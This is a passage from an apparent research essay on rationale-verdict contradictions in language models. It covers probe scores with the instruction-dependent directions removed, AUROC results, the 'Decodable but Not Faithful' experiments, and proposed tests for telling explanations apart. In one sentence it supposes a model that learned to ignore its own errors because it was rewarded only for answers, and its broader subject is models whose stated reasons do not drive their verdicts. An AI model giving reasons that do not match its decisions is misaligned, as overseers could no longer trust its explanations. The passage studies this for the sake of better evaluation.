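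A score developed on the ordinary question worked poorly when the meaning of the answer was reversed. To repair it, the researchers compared the model's states for the same case under different instructions. The case was identical, so consistent differences had to come from the instructions. These differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which the researchers removed from the score:

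isolated direction = w − EEᵀw

Here w is the original scoring direction and the columns of E are the directions that change with the instructions. Finding E required no correct answers, and the researchers left the reversed conditions below out of the estimate. These are the average AUROCs over 14 combinations of model and question set:

| Instruction | Model's own verdict | Original score | Isolated score |
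|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? Yes or No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Is the answer incorrect? Yes or No | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |

Replacing Yes and No with the letters A and B hardly affected the original score. The score worked less well when a negative word had to express approval or a positive word disapproval, and this drop appeared late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the score worked about equally well for the ordinary question, the negated one and "No means correct" (0.78 to 0.79). Nine-tenths of the way through, it was still at 0.81 for the ordinary question but had fallen to about 0.64 for the other two. This agrees with Feldhus and colleagues' account, in which the judgement forms first and the format interferes later.

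The researchers next built the score from the model's own answers to the ordinary question instead of the official answers. They applied the isolated version of the score while the model answered the negated question, and looked only at items where the two answers expressed opposite judgements. The score still predicted the model's original verdict, with a median AUROC of 0.953 (range 0.760 to 0.995 across 12 combinations of model and question set).

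This figure is limited evidence. Two yes-or-no answers conflict here only when the model gives the same word to both questions, such as "Yes, it is correct" and "Yes, it is incorrect", so a score that merely detected an upcoming "Yes" would also predict the original verdict on those items. The result for all items is better evidence, because it includes those where the model properly switched words. Across all items, the isolated score predicted the original verdict with a median of 0.924. On trivia questions, where Qwen2.5-14B switched words 79% of the time, the isolated score reached 0.933 and the unrepaired score 0.085. The unrepaired score was therefore mostly tracking whether the answer was "Yes" or "No", while the isolated score was not.

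It is less clear whether the signal should be called a "judgement". A score fitted to the model's state at the end of the proposed answer, before the model was asked whether the answer was correct, already reached 0.741, so some of the signal may just be a general impression of the answer. The signal does influence the verdict somewhat. Pushing the model's activity along the scoring direction, from one standard deviation below to one above, made "correct" verdicts 9.3 percentage points more common.

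These results suggest how a model could give a sound rationale with a wrong label. Suppose GPT-5-mini internally judged that the thermostat draft was right, and that judgement guided both the rationale and the label. In the rationale, the model could express the judgement in full sentences. For the label, it had to turn approval of the draft into "incorrect" for the grader, and the late part of the network that handles such reversals may have failed. This is an inference, since neither study examined written rationales, and Jang and colleagues tested only brief verdicts from models of up to 32 billion parameters.

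### Readable information may not be what produces the label

A researcher can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's internal states although the model doesn't use it. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, investigated this gap with GPT-2, an old and small model, and with even smaller ones. Each example contained a problem, a rationale and a claim whose truth a program could establish. A simple classifier tried to predict the program's answer from the model's internal states over the rationale, and training adjusted the model to make that possible:

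total loss = text loss + a × claim loss + b × classifier loss

The researchers then ran increasingly demanding tests. They checked whether the written claim was right and whether the classifier could recover the answer from the rationale's states (*decodability*). Next they swapped rationales to see whether the classifier followed the new one. Finally they tested for causal influence by replacing the internal states to see whether the written claim changed.

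In one experiment, the model had to say whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept a short proof. The classifier recovered Lean's answer from the rationale in all 200 test cases, but the model's written claim was right in only 64% of them. When the researchers paired proofs with rationales that argued the opposite, the classifier followed the rationale every time.

Perfect decodability was easy to achieve here because the rationales were stock sentences that gave away the outcome, such as a remark that the proof doesn't establish its conclusion. Even so, the model wrote the right claim only 64% of the time. In about 72 of the 200 cases, it wrote the wrong claim after a rationale that pointed to the right one. When the classifier read the whole example instead of only the rationale, the same kind of model wrote the right claim 99% of the time.

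The clearest causal test used an artificial task with eight possible answers and a two-layer model. The researchers ran the model on one example, saved its states over the rationale, and inserted them into a run on another example. When they replaced the states after the first layer, the claim followed the saved states in 73% to 89% of 64 pairs, depending on the training variant, compared with 31% without the special training. Replacing the states after the second layer never had this effect, because no later layer could carry the information to the claim. So the trained rationale states did drive the claim in this toy setting. With the Lean proofs, similar replacements strongly changed the classifier's output, but their effect on the written claim was too erratic to support the same conclusion.

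A third experiment produced something close to the contradictions in code review. The model received a standard sorting routine, correctly labelled its running time as growing with the square of the list's length, and explained that the code adds up a list in a single pass. Across the reviewed examples, the prose gave the right running time only about 18% of the time, although the classifier could recover the program's answers from the internal states almost perfectly. Ananthula and Kumarappan had trained the model on code paired with mismatched explanations, so bad prose was to be expected. Increasing the classifier's weight in the loss by a factor of 10,000 didn't help. The classifier was soon perfect, so its part of the loss no longer provided a training signal, and that part had never acted directly on the words.

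A high AUROC like Jang and colleagues' is therefore not enough on its own to show that the signal produced the verdict. The 9.3-point shift is causal evidence, but the effect is modest.

### Three accounts of a contradiction

The contradiction may come from a *label-writing slip*, in which the model reaches a judgement and expresses it in the rationale but then writes the wrong label. Another possibility is a *verdict fixed before the reasons*, which the reasons then happen not to support. Or the model may write its reasons first and then decide on some other basis.

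Two changes to the courier's loan application would help to tell these apart. Suppose the rationale recommends the loan and the verdict is "reject". A tester could rewrite the rationale to recommend refusal and let the model produce the verdict again, or could keep the rationale and change the labels. The accounts imply different results, though these are predictions and not findings:

| Account | Rationale rewritten to argue the opposite | Label format changed |
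|---|---|---|
| Label-writing slip | The verdict changes too, and may contradict the new rationale | Contradictions become rarer if the new format removes a confusing reversal |
| Verdict fixed before the reasons | The verdict stays the same | The same decision appears in the new format, and the contradiction remains |
| Reasons the verdict ignores | The verdict stays the same | The same decision appears in the new format, and the contradiction remains |

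The first test works only if the model writes the rationale before the verdict. The second depends on choosing the right change. Going by Jang and colleagues' results, replacing "accept" and "reject" with A and B would probably have little effect, while removing a negation could have a large one.

Neither test separates the last two accounts, which differ in when the model decides. A tester could separate them by making the model answer before it writes any reasons. If this early verdict nearly always matches the final one, the model probably decided first. If the two verdicts often differ and rewriting the reasons still has no effect, the model probably decided later, based on something other than those reasons.

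Different contradictions may have different causes. The hardware reviewers that corrected themselves after giving a verdict fit the second account, since their contradictions disappeared when they traced the circuit first. The third account fits a model that learned to disregard its own miscounting because it was rewarded only for its answers. In code review, the contradictions run mostly in one direction, which a slip could explain only if it favoured one label. Experiments with planted arguments come close to the rewriting test, but a model may reject a planted argument for good reasons.

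For GPT-5-mini, the natural test is to ask whether the *draft* is correct, which removes one layer of indirection from the question. If the contradictions came from slips in labelling, most should disappear. But rewording a prompt can also change the judgement. When *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* removed four labels such as "hallucinations" from the grader's feedback and kept its argument, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at high reasoning effort rose from 0.700 to 0.815. A tester would need to confirm that the rationales still reached the same conclusions before attributing an improvement to fewer slips.
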